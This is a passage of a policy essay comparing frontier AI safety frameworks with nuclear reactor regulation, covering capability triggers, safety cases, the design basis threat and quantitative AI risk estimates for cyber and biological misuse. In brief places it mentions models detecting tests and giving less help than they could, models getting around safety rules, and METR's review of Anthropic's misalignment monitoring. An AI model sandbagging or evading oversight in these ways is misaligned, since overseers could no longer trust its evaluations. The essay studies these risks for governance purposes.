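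| | Published framework | Risk modelling | Acceptance criteria | Probability set by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk | Required for each systemic risk | Required, but the company sets them | None |
| California's SB 53 | Required | No set method | The company sets its own thresholds | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required | No set method | No set level of risk | None |

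The two state laws set numerical thresholds for severity. Anterola and colleagues summarise the laws' definition of a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for still larger disasters and handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but does not specify whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is material.

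## Whether capability triggers resemble the early deterministic stage

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, though usually not with reactor safety. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups. Three cover the control of the first atomic weapons, rivalry between states, and international bodies. The newest covers domestic safety regulation, where researchers recommend risk limits set in advance, a strong oversight agency, liability rules and incident reporting. Hatz's summary of this group mentions neither design-basis accidents nor the later use of probabilities.

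Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it can supply concepts or warn people about what will not work. This is a good defence of a loose comparison, but the claim that AI rules have reached the same stage as reactor rules before 1975 needs more support, because it implies that the two sets of rules have the same structure and weaknesses, and perhaps the same future.

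### Five premises

The claim depends on five premises about the early reactor rules and capability triggers:

1. Both attach a fixed response to a fixed condition.
2. Both leave out probabilities because nobody could estimate them reliably.
3. Both depend on experts' judgement of which dangers are credible.
4. Both include a margin for error.
5. Both neglect dangers outside the chosen list.

Deterministic reactor analysis and capability triggers both pair a condition with a response, but a different part of the pair is tested in each. In a reactor analysis, the engineer assumes the condition, such as a broken pipe, and calculates whether the safety systems keep the fuel below 2,200°F. With a capability trigger, the evaluator tests whether the model performs well enough to show a certain ability, which is the condition, and the policy prescribes the response.

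AI companies' responses are also less fixed. Anthropic specified its ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them, but it never fully defined those for ASL-4. OpenAI worked out its safeguards for a Critical model only after warning that it might have one. The AEC changed some of its requirements too. According to Wellock, a 1965 draft of its design criteria required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. After experts lost confidence in the containments of large reactors, the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". In 2026, Anthropic similarly withdrew commitments it no longer thought it could keep alone, although it blamed competition rather than a technical discovery.

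Capability triggers resemble the early deterministic stage more closely in their lack of reliable probabilities. By the mid-1960s the AEC had two accident estimates that were too far apart to be useful. Wellock writes that the AEC, unable to quantify the risk, "made a virtue of its qualitative safety approach". Koessler and colleagues likewise judged in 2024 that estimates of harm from AI were highly unreliable.

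However, the AEC did use a probability when it excluded the most severe accidents, known as Class 9, from its environmental reviews. It judged their probability to be about one in 100 million and therefore considered them not credible. In March 1973 the President's Council on Environmental Quality told the AEC that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted it to justify the exclusion. If the AEC considered such accidents incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so". Anthropic's description of severe undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" also depends on a belief about likelihood, so a rule can rely on judgments of probability without stating them.

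Both kinds of rule depend on expert judgement, and the experts disagree. All four reactor manufacturers argued that a reactor's failure to shut down in an emergency was not a credible event. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put its probability at between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and the dispute remained unresolved for 15 years. AI companies disagree about cyberattacks, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have triggers and Anthropic has none. But the AEC's staff could reject a manufacturer's opinion about what was credible, while each AI company decides this for itself.

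Margins have the same purpose in both fields, but reactor engineers understand theirs better. When they assume 20 per cent more decay heat, they know how much the calculated fuel temperature will rise. An AI evaluator who removes a model's refusals and gives it better tools also makes a pessimistic assumption, but does not know how much ability the test still misses.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a margin that would cover a year of expected progress in the prompts and supporting software used with a model, as well as some further training. The developer would have to reassess the model once improvements had used up the margin. The size of the margin depends on forecasts of progress, and Anthropic gave up its own numerical buffer in 2024 partly because it could not make such forecasts with confidence.

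In the 1960s General Electric argued that the AEC's list of design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident, and WASH-1400 later supported this. Capability triggers may have the same weakness, because developers choose them with extreme harms in mind. For example, a model that reaches no trigger might raise the success rate of 1,000 cyberattacks a year from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If each success costs $5 million, the model adds $25 million in expected harm a year. Another model might reach a trigger because it could enable a $10 billion attack, but if such an attack happens only once in 1,000 years, the model adds $10 million in expected harm a year.

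A developer may still have good reason to worry more about the $10 billion attack, since society can recover more easily from many small losses than from a single enormous one. But a developer who looked only at the triggers could not tell that the model below them was doing more expected harm.

### Reactor power and model capability

A more serious problem with the analogy is that capability evaluations and design-basis analyses measure different things. A design-basis analysis tests whether a plant's pumps, pipes and backup power can together withstand a fault, while a capability evaluation measures the source of the danger. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a capability score should be an input to a risk model, not its result.

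The corresponding measurement for a reactor is its thermal power, which largely determines how much decay heat the safety systems must remove. The nearest precedent for a capability trigger would then be the exclusion distance of the 1940s, which grew with the square root of a reactor's power. This comparison is an inference from how the two rules work and is not an established view in AI policy.

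Like the formula, a capability trigger bases the required protection on one measurable property, without any analysis of how that protection might fail. A compute threshold is even closer to the formula, because developers can count operations far more exactly than they can measure abilities.

Capability triggers don't match the early deterministic stage perfectly. An AI filter has to work against people trying to defeat it, whereas distance reduces the harm to the public however a reactor fails. A developer can also get credit under Google DeepMind's cyber trigger for restricting access to a model, but a safer design earned no credit under the formula.

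After a model reaches a trigger, its developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, and this argument is a closer counterpart to design-basis analysis. Like the analysis of a broken pipe, it starts by assuming that something goes wrong, in this case that a determined person attacks the model. The developer then tries to show that the filters, monitoring and access controls will hold. Buhl and colleagues distinguish this from an "inability argument", in which the developer claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, much like claiming that a reactor is too small to endanger its neighbours.

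These arguments are still harder to check than the reactor analysis was. The AEC specified the pipe break, the additional equipment failure and the temperature limit, so two engineers could compare their answers. An outside engineer could not tell from OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy which attacks the safeguards must withstand, or how many may succeed.

The analogy is therefore weak for triggers alone. It is stronger for a company's whole policy, which combines a measure of the danger with an argument about protection. However, that argument is much less developed than the AEC's analysis of emergency cooling was by 1974.

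### The design basis threat

Many triggers concern people who would misuse a model deliberately, and a list of equipment failures is a poor guide to what such people would do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles deliberate attacks on nuclear plants through a separate rule, the **design basis threat**, which describes the attackers that a plant's guards, barriers and other protections must be able to defeat. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, the design basis threat has been in section 73.1 of the regulations since 1979, and plants must defend against it with "high assurance".

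*Purpose and scope*, in the version of the Code of Federal Regulations current in July 2026, describes attackers who are well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from a knowledgeable insider. Owners must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyberattack. The published rule doesn't specify how many attackers there would be or how often attacks would occur.

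*Why a Design Basis Threat?* (Burnett, 1988) explains that the NRC had decided nuclear plants needed physical security, but there was no credible threat to design it against. The agency therefore created a hypothetical attacker after studying past incidents and consulting experts on terrorism, crime and security. It chose the attacker's characteristics to lead owners to provide the level of protection it wanted, rather than deriving them from a forecast.

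#### Whether the NRC estimates how often attacks happen

The NRC's commissioners have said there is "no meaningful way" to estimate the probability that terrorists would target a specific facility, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. Opponents of renewing the licences of the Catawba and McGuire plants had argued that the NRC should consider terrorism, and a licensing board referred the issue to the commissioners in January 2002.

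The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a partial exception, a study of whether an additional cooling system would make new reactors less vulnerable to sabotage. The analysts started with existing accident assessments and changed some inputs to account for sabotage, including how often a plant loses outside power and how often both emergency generators fail. This method can help compare designs, but it does not provide a record of how often saboteurs attack.

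Without a frequency for attacks, people have argued about how strong the hypothetical attacker should be. POGO (2006), a watchdog group, claimed that the NRC had assumed three attackers before September 2001 and, two years later, only five, although 19 terrorists took part in the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), critics wanted plants to prepare for several coordinated attacks. When the NRC revised its description of the threat in 2003, it indicated that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against some attacks, such as one from the air. The description of the attacker thus depends on both what terrorists might do and what the NRC thinks it can demand of a company.

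The argument continues over nuclear security rules. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced plans to replace prescriptive rules with a performance-based framework that would address "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could use the framework to weaken their protection dramatically.

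#### What this implies for misuse triggers

The NRC has required protection against attackers for 47 years without stating how often attacks will occur, while adding more and more probabilities to its accident rules. A misuse trigger's lack of a probability therefore does not, by itself, show that the rule is at an early stage.

Some AI rules already specify a fixed attacker. Anthropic's trigger for known biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. Its security standard is a closer match because it lists the kinds of attacker who must not be able to steal a model. Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from that standard in 2025, whereas the NRC requires plants to prepare for insiders who disable alarms or join a violent attack.

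But the number of attempts is more important for a widely used AI model than for a nuclear plant. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. One attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

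A guard force that defeats 99 per cent of attacks may be good enough if attacks are very rare, even if nobody knows exactly how rare. A developer cannot judge whether a 99 per cent effective filter is good enough without a rough idea of how many people will try to get past it. The attempts also may not be independent, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it, just as one maintenance mistake can disable two pumps.

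AI could also make the NRC's description of a hypothetical attacker out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts. The participants generally thought AI would help attackers most with choosing a vulnerable plant and planning the attack, because a model can combine details from licence applications, court records and other public documents. The paper concludes that a "static, checklist approach" to security will not be effective. The NRC monitors threats and can update its description, but past attacks are a limited guide to what people could do with new tools.

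### Physical theory, speed and who writes the rules

Reactor engineers can calculate the effects of an accident that has never happened, because they understand how heat, water and metal behave. Developers have no comparable theory for calculating a model's abilities from its weights. Touzet and colleagues describe current models as "grown" from data and computation rather than assembled from parts that people designed and can examine separately.

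They argue that this makes a fixed list of design-basis accidents unworkable for advanced AI. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways to list, new abilities may appear unexpectedly, and models can find ways around safety rules. Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of AI.

This is a strong argument against expecting a list to be complete. It is a weaker argument against using one as a minimum, since the AEC's list was also incomplete and still led companies to install useful equipment. The ability of models to get around rules is the harder problem, because reactor accidents do not adapt to the safeguards against them. A reactor that can withstand a broken pipe today will probably withstand one next week.

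Reactor regulators also had more time. The NRC adopted its station blackout rule in 1988, 13 years after WASH-1400 identified the danger, and could still apply it to plants that had been running all along. New AI models arrive about every two months, by thezvi's estimate, so a trigger that took 13 years to write would be useless for the models that prompted it. However, AI companies can change or withdraw a model much faster than a plant owner can rebuild a containment, unless they have released the model's weights to the public.

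Perhaps the most important difference is who writes the rules. The AEC was not very independent, but it was a public agency that critics could challenge at hearings and in court. Manufacturers could ask for a different limit but could not adopt one on their own.

AI companies write their own triggers, judge whether their models have reached them and revise them at will, even where the law requires thresholds. The equivalent in the 1960s would have been letting reactor manufacturers decide which accidents were credible. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, thought research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

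### The criticism from safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with weaker ones and kept the old names. They reject the idea that the companies are following the usual course of safety engineering. Their main concern is the military use of general-purpose models, but they also criticise company safety policies directly.

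Khlaaf and Myers West say that in traditional safety engineering, an analyst examines how a particular system could cause harm in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and there is no general test for every kind of vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore doubt that a model's score on general tasks can show whether it is safe for a job such as selecting military targets.

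Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the order in which companies set risk limits and make safety cases. In their view, society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers should then use a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. They say that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to set the limit.

They give the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use for protective systems as an example of proper limits. At the lowest of the four levels, a system may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Nobody can place a promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" on this scale, because the promise includes no failure rate and the companies do not define the catastrophe precisely.

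Khlaaf and Myers West's most persuasive criticism is that AI companies both assess the danger and decide how much of it the public should bear. This would be a problem even if the companies' evaluations were perfect. The criticism draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later studied acceptable risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave the decision to accept them to others.

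However, Khlaaf and Myers West's account of nuclear history is too favourable in describing safety limits for reactors and similar technologies as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation. The AEC's staff used an informal target of one major accident in a million years, and the NRC published its safety goals only in 1986. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, along with a much lower design target. If ordinary accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, that upper limit is 200 times what the NRC's later goal allows for early deaths. Wellock writes that Starr thought cautious experts had created "nuclear hypochondriacs", and that later researchers found "safe enough" much harder to quantify than Starr had imagined.

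Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of capability evaluations is also less convincing for misuse than for military systems. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not malfunctioned, unlike a targeting system that picks the wrong building, so an analysis of malfunctions could miss the danger. They reply that misuse is nothing new, and cite nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. The design basis threat supports them, because nuclear regulators already had a method for deliberate attacks. But that method does not start with a quantified risk limit, as Khlaaf and Myers West think AI rules should.

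#### The case for capability triggers

Developers can defend capability triggers on practical grounds, because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it, whereas estimates of harm depend on unknown users and circumstances. A test of ability can also cover many uses. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, its developer does not need to study every setting in which someone might ask for that help. Buhl and colleagues accordingly allow a safety case to cover widespread, open-ended use rather than a single application.

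This defence works only while the model lacks the capability. Once the model has it, the developer has to assess who can use the model, what they might do and whether the safeguards will stop them. That assessment is much closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want.

Buhl and colleagues also favour flexibility because future models are poorly understood and safeguards are changing quickly, so a detailed promise may prove inappropriate. They would let developers use whatever methods suit a particular model, provided they can show that the result is safe enough. They add that critics say safety cases can provide false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work.

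Although their sympathies differ, both groups think that following a company's own policy is not enough. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer must also justify the triggers by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to release. Their illustrative safety case requires the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below 10⁻⁷ a year.

The AEC could not have met this standard. It could show that a plant had passed the required tests, but not how much risk remained. WASH-1400's estimate of the chance of a core melt surprised even Rasmussen. AI developers also do not know how much risk remains below their triggers, so this resemblance is closer than most of those in the five premises.

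### Whether regulation develops in stages

The word "stage" suggests that AI rules will eventually adopt probabilities because reactor rules did. Wellock warns that even in the nuclear case, WASH-1400's eventual success has given histories of probabilistic risk assessment a "narrative of inevitability" that hides decades of failed attempts and the AEC's serious doubts about starting the study.

The shift from deterministic to probabilistic reasoning about reactor safety was gradual and began before 1975. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that reactor safety had become probabilistic in 1966, when experts realised that a containment might fail. They could no longer claim that a disastrous release was impossible, so they had to argue that it was very unlikely. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a curve that set the largest acceptable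 release of radioactive iodine for an accident of a given probability. He made the curve stricter for large accidents because he believed that the public feared one large accident more than many small ones.

General Electric also wanted a probabilistic approach in the 1960s. It proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that containment designers could assume it would prevent major core damage. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that the company undervalued protective layers that worked in different ways. A manufacturer could use probabilities to justify removing a layer of protection, which gave the AEC a reason to resist them besides the shortage of data.

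Other industries combine the two approaches in different ways, as a survey by Touzet and colleagues shows:

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probability or estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Withstand the design-basis accidents | Estimate the plant's overall risk |
| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst point in take-off | Rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
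| Cybersecurity | Score the severity of known software flaws | Estimate expected financial losses |
| Finance | Survive a specified severe recession | Estimate how large losses could be |
| Submarines | Prove with verified evidence that the hull is watertight | Study the fire risk of new batteries |

Aviation comes closest to the nuclear pattern. Its regulators had relied mainly on fixed design rules, but between the late 1990s and the 2010s they also began requiring companies to identify hazards and estimate their likelihood. They kept the engine-failure test, which an aircraft must pass no matter how unlikely the failure is.

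Banks rely much more on probability. A common measure, *value at risk*, is the loss a bank expects not to exceed over a given period, at a given level of confidence. If its one-day figure is $1 million at 95 per cent confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on one day in 20, but the figure does not measure how much more. To make up for this weakness, regulators also use a deterministic test of whether banks could survive a fixed, severe scenario.

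The US Navy uses probability in almost the opposite way from reactor regulators, who trusted it most where they had long records of similar equipment. The Navy's core requirements for submarine hulls do not depend on probabilities, but analysts have used probabilities to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries, for which there was no established body of verified evidence.

The five industries show that probabilities do not always replace fixed requirements, though five are too few to establish a general law. The NRC's own rules also retain fixed requirements. Part 53 still includes design-basis accidents, and the design basis threat still has no attack frequency.

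Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should also combine the two approaches. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must be zero" and that regulators should require deterministic proof of safety against them. Their survey does not support such a high standard. A design-basis analysis shows that a plant can withstand a particular accident, but it does not rule out a worse one, such as the tsunami at Fukushima. Touzet and colleagues also accept that developers cannot yet provide such proof for current AI models, and they call for research on models that could be proved safe.

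## Whether AI risk estimates can yet support probabilistic criteria

Koessler and colleagues propose a way for AI companies to use probability estimates before anyone can fully trust them. A company would first set a limit on acceptable risk, such as how far a new AI model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then trace how a model could contribute to such an attack, estimate how capable the model would have to be to exceed that limit, and use that level as the capability trigger. The company would base its decisions mainly on the trigger, and give the probabilities more weight as the estimates became more reliable.

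Koessler and colleagues found that few industries use risk limits in this indirect way, but that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. The commission uses its safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements. Its station blackout rule similarly bases a fixed requirement on the likelihood of a blackout.

The proposal is risk-informed in the NRC's sense, but looser than Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC will usually refuse a plant owner's request if the estimated risk is clearly too high. Under the proposal, an AI company in the same position might only have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could keep a trigger that looked too lax by its own estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or thought the benefits were large enough.

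Koessler and colleagues are this cautious because there have been few incidents to learn from, and because researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists and on society's weak points. When a limit depends on a company's estimate, the company also has a reason to keep that estimate low. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

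### How analysts build an estimate

The research organisation SaferAI has published a method for estimating how much harm AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
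3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as a score on a standard test.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm, with a range.

Suppose criminals try to extort money from hospitals 100 times a year. They have to get into a hospital's network, take control of it and disable the backups, and each successful attack costs $50 million. An AI model then attracts more criminals and helps them with the first two stages:

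Without AI: 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $50 million = $10 million a year

With AI: 150 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million = $45 million a year

Each of the five factors might be three times too high or too low. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so the second figure could be from about $0.19 million to $10.9 billion.

That is the extreme case, and if the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out. Treating each factor of three as a 90 per cent range on a lognormal curve gives a 90 per cent range for the total of about $4 million to $525 million. The median is still $45 million, but the mean is about $137 million. The NRC uses the mean for reactors, and on that measure the AI model would fail a limit of $100 million a year, although its median is below the limit.

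However, the errors are probably related. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, says that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Accounting for the relationships is laborious, because a risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. Common-cause failures created a similar problem for reactor analysts.

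An estimate of how much AI increases the expected harm can be more reliable than an estimate of the total. In the hospital example, AI multiplies the expected harm by 4.5. That ratio does not depend on the $50 million or on the chance of disabling the backups, because both are the same with and without AI and so cancel out. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that AI had made the problem several times worse without knowing the original expected harm.

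SaferAI combines experts' ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. Each run uses values from only one expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. SaferAI also represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors depend on which, with probabilities attached.

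*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on cyber risk, and works through phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access or money) as an example. It finds that companies' cyber triggers often have little connection to evidence. Even the AI company Magic, which specifies a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, sets no limit on the attacks that might follow. Bayesian networks can include defences and take in new evidence as it arrives, but a standard network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

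#### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) departs further from the reactor method. An engineer can estimate how often a power network fails from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but current AI models do not divide into such parts and may fail in new ways. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. SaferAI avoids some of this difficulty by dividing up the attack rather than the AI model.

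Wisakanto and colleagues instead give assessors a workbook that covers what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They then place each harm's likelihood and severity in bands that span roughly a factor of ten or more. Wisakanto and colleagues favor wide coverage because, in their view, "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one.

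Such bands are a more honest way to express estimates as uncertain as the one for hospitals. But they are too coarse for many comparisons, since $10 million and $45 million could fall in the same band. Murray and colleagues add that such a systematic search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### SaferAI's study of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. It represents AI ability using two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

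Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. This scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their disagreements and answered again.

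Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with AI as capable as the best models of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. AI raised the estimates mainly by increasing the number of attackers in some scenarios, and mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

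In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which removed the small chance of very large losses and so lowered the average.

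The team could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small businesses. Their probability estimates were close, within 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes 70 per cent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine results thus depend on simulated experts who gave much lower totals than people did in the only direct test. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts were not always careful either, and one of them gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

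The estimates also became less certain as the assumed AI became more capable, which is awkward for developers because their hardest decisions concern models more capable than any yet released. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which defences to strengthen first. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI model and left out any new defences, so the study cannot show whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

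The study also became outdated quickly. The best model in the study had solved about 55 per cent of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure of risk because models were solving about 93 per cent of it.

### A cyber estimate for one AI model

Anterola and colleagues estimated the additional harm that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the result depends heavily on the starting figure.

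The evidence of ability comes from tests in which AI models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview later did so in six out of ten.

They concluded that public access to Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Nearly three quarters of this came from common crimes such as phishing and routine malware, where defenders already use AI too. If better defences prevented all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

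The authors are frank about how little supports these amounts. They chose the figures for each type of crime so that they would add up to $500 billion. The effects of restricting access are their own assumptions, and they did not carry the uncertainty in each input through to the total. The only strong claim they make is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year, a benchmark they borrow from state AI laws. (The laws apply the figure to a single incident, so the comparison is loose.)

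The claim holds under some fairly harsh assumptions. Starting from the lowest figure, $100 billion, and assuming no added harm from common crimes still gives about $3.7 billion. But if the remaining inputs were also four times too high, the total would fall below $1 billion. Some of those inputs are the paper's own guesses about how much a model helps skilled attackers.

The calculation implies that a company that wanted to stay below $1 billion by vetting its customers would have to reduce harmful access to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. This is a useful target for an auditor. Checking whether a company meets it would require measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, and how easily criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues note that some of this information may not exist publicly.

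They recommend a capability trigger as a common minimum for all companies. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget. They base this trigger on the jump from no completions to some, and say it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. So even for the best-documented misuse risk, they did not derive the trigger from a limit on harm, the approach Koessler and colleagues propose. The test result is also uncertain, since two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

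### Why biological weapons do not yet have a number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but stopped before reaching an estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning through obtaining and producing the agent to releasing it and evading detection. The total again depends on the number of attempts, their success rate and the harm they cause. For the sophisticated attacks that worry them, the number of attempts in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still supply figures, but there are no data to test them against.

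Most tests also measure the stages where knowledge is the main obstacle. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of planning an attack well and a 0.001 chance of getting through all the remaining stages. Perfect advice on planning only doubles the overall chance, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that helped with the later stages could do much more harm, but few tests cover them. The example may make attacks look harder than they are, because there can be several ways to obtain or release an agent, and the attacker needs only one. Automated laboratories and specialised biological software are also gradually making some of the practical stages easier.

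Trials with people give more direct evidence. Anthropic compared experts working with and without its models, and found that those with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory procedures. The ratio was 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials were small and that Anthropic published no uncertainty ranges, so the changes may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and give less help than it could.

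*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is strong evidence against a very large effect, at least for those people, models and tasks. The trial is also the closest equivalent in biology to testing a pump, because it measures one part of the problem directly instead of asking experts to estimate it.

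The result is much less informative about modest uplift, especially if the tasks are hard. Suppose that 4 of 76 people succeed without help and 8 of 77 succeed with it. The model appears to have doubled the chance of success, but a gap at least that large would arise by luck more than one time in five even if the model had no effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

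The trial also cannot show how much newer models would help the same novices, how much any model would help a trained biologist, or how many people would attempt an attack. A developer could use it to correct one or two factors in a risk estimate but would have to guess the others.

### Loss of control and METR's review

Researchers have even less basis for estimating the risk of loss of control. Anterola and colleagues think it is currently infeasible to model how automated AI research could lead to harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They instead propose a trigger that a model would reach if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the usual trend for at least three months. This trigger measures the speed of progress but not how much danger that speed creates.

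METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

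The review resembles the Lewis group's criticism of WASH-1400. Neither group of reviewers rejected the main conclusion, but both found the support for it weaker than its authors had implied. Both also found that the public had received too favourable a picture. The Lewis group criticised an Executive Summary that described the study badly, and METR saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

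The two cases differ in other respects. WASH-1400 included its calculations, so the Lewis group could find a faulty step and work out how much it changed the result. Reviewers cannot do that when a risk is rated only as "low". The Lewis group also accepted the study's basic method, whereas METR's doubts about detection call the method itself into question, because a method that cannot detect a high risk will produce a low estimate even when the risk is high.

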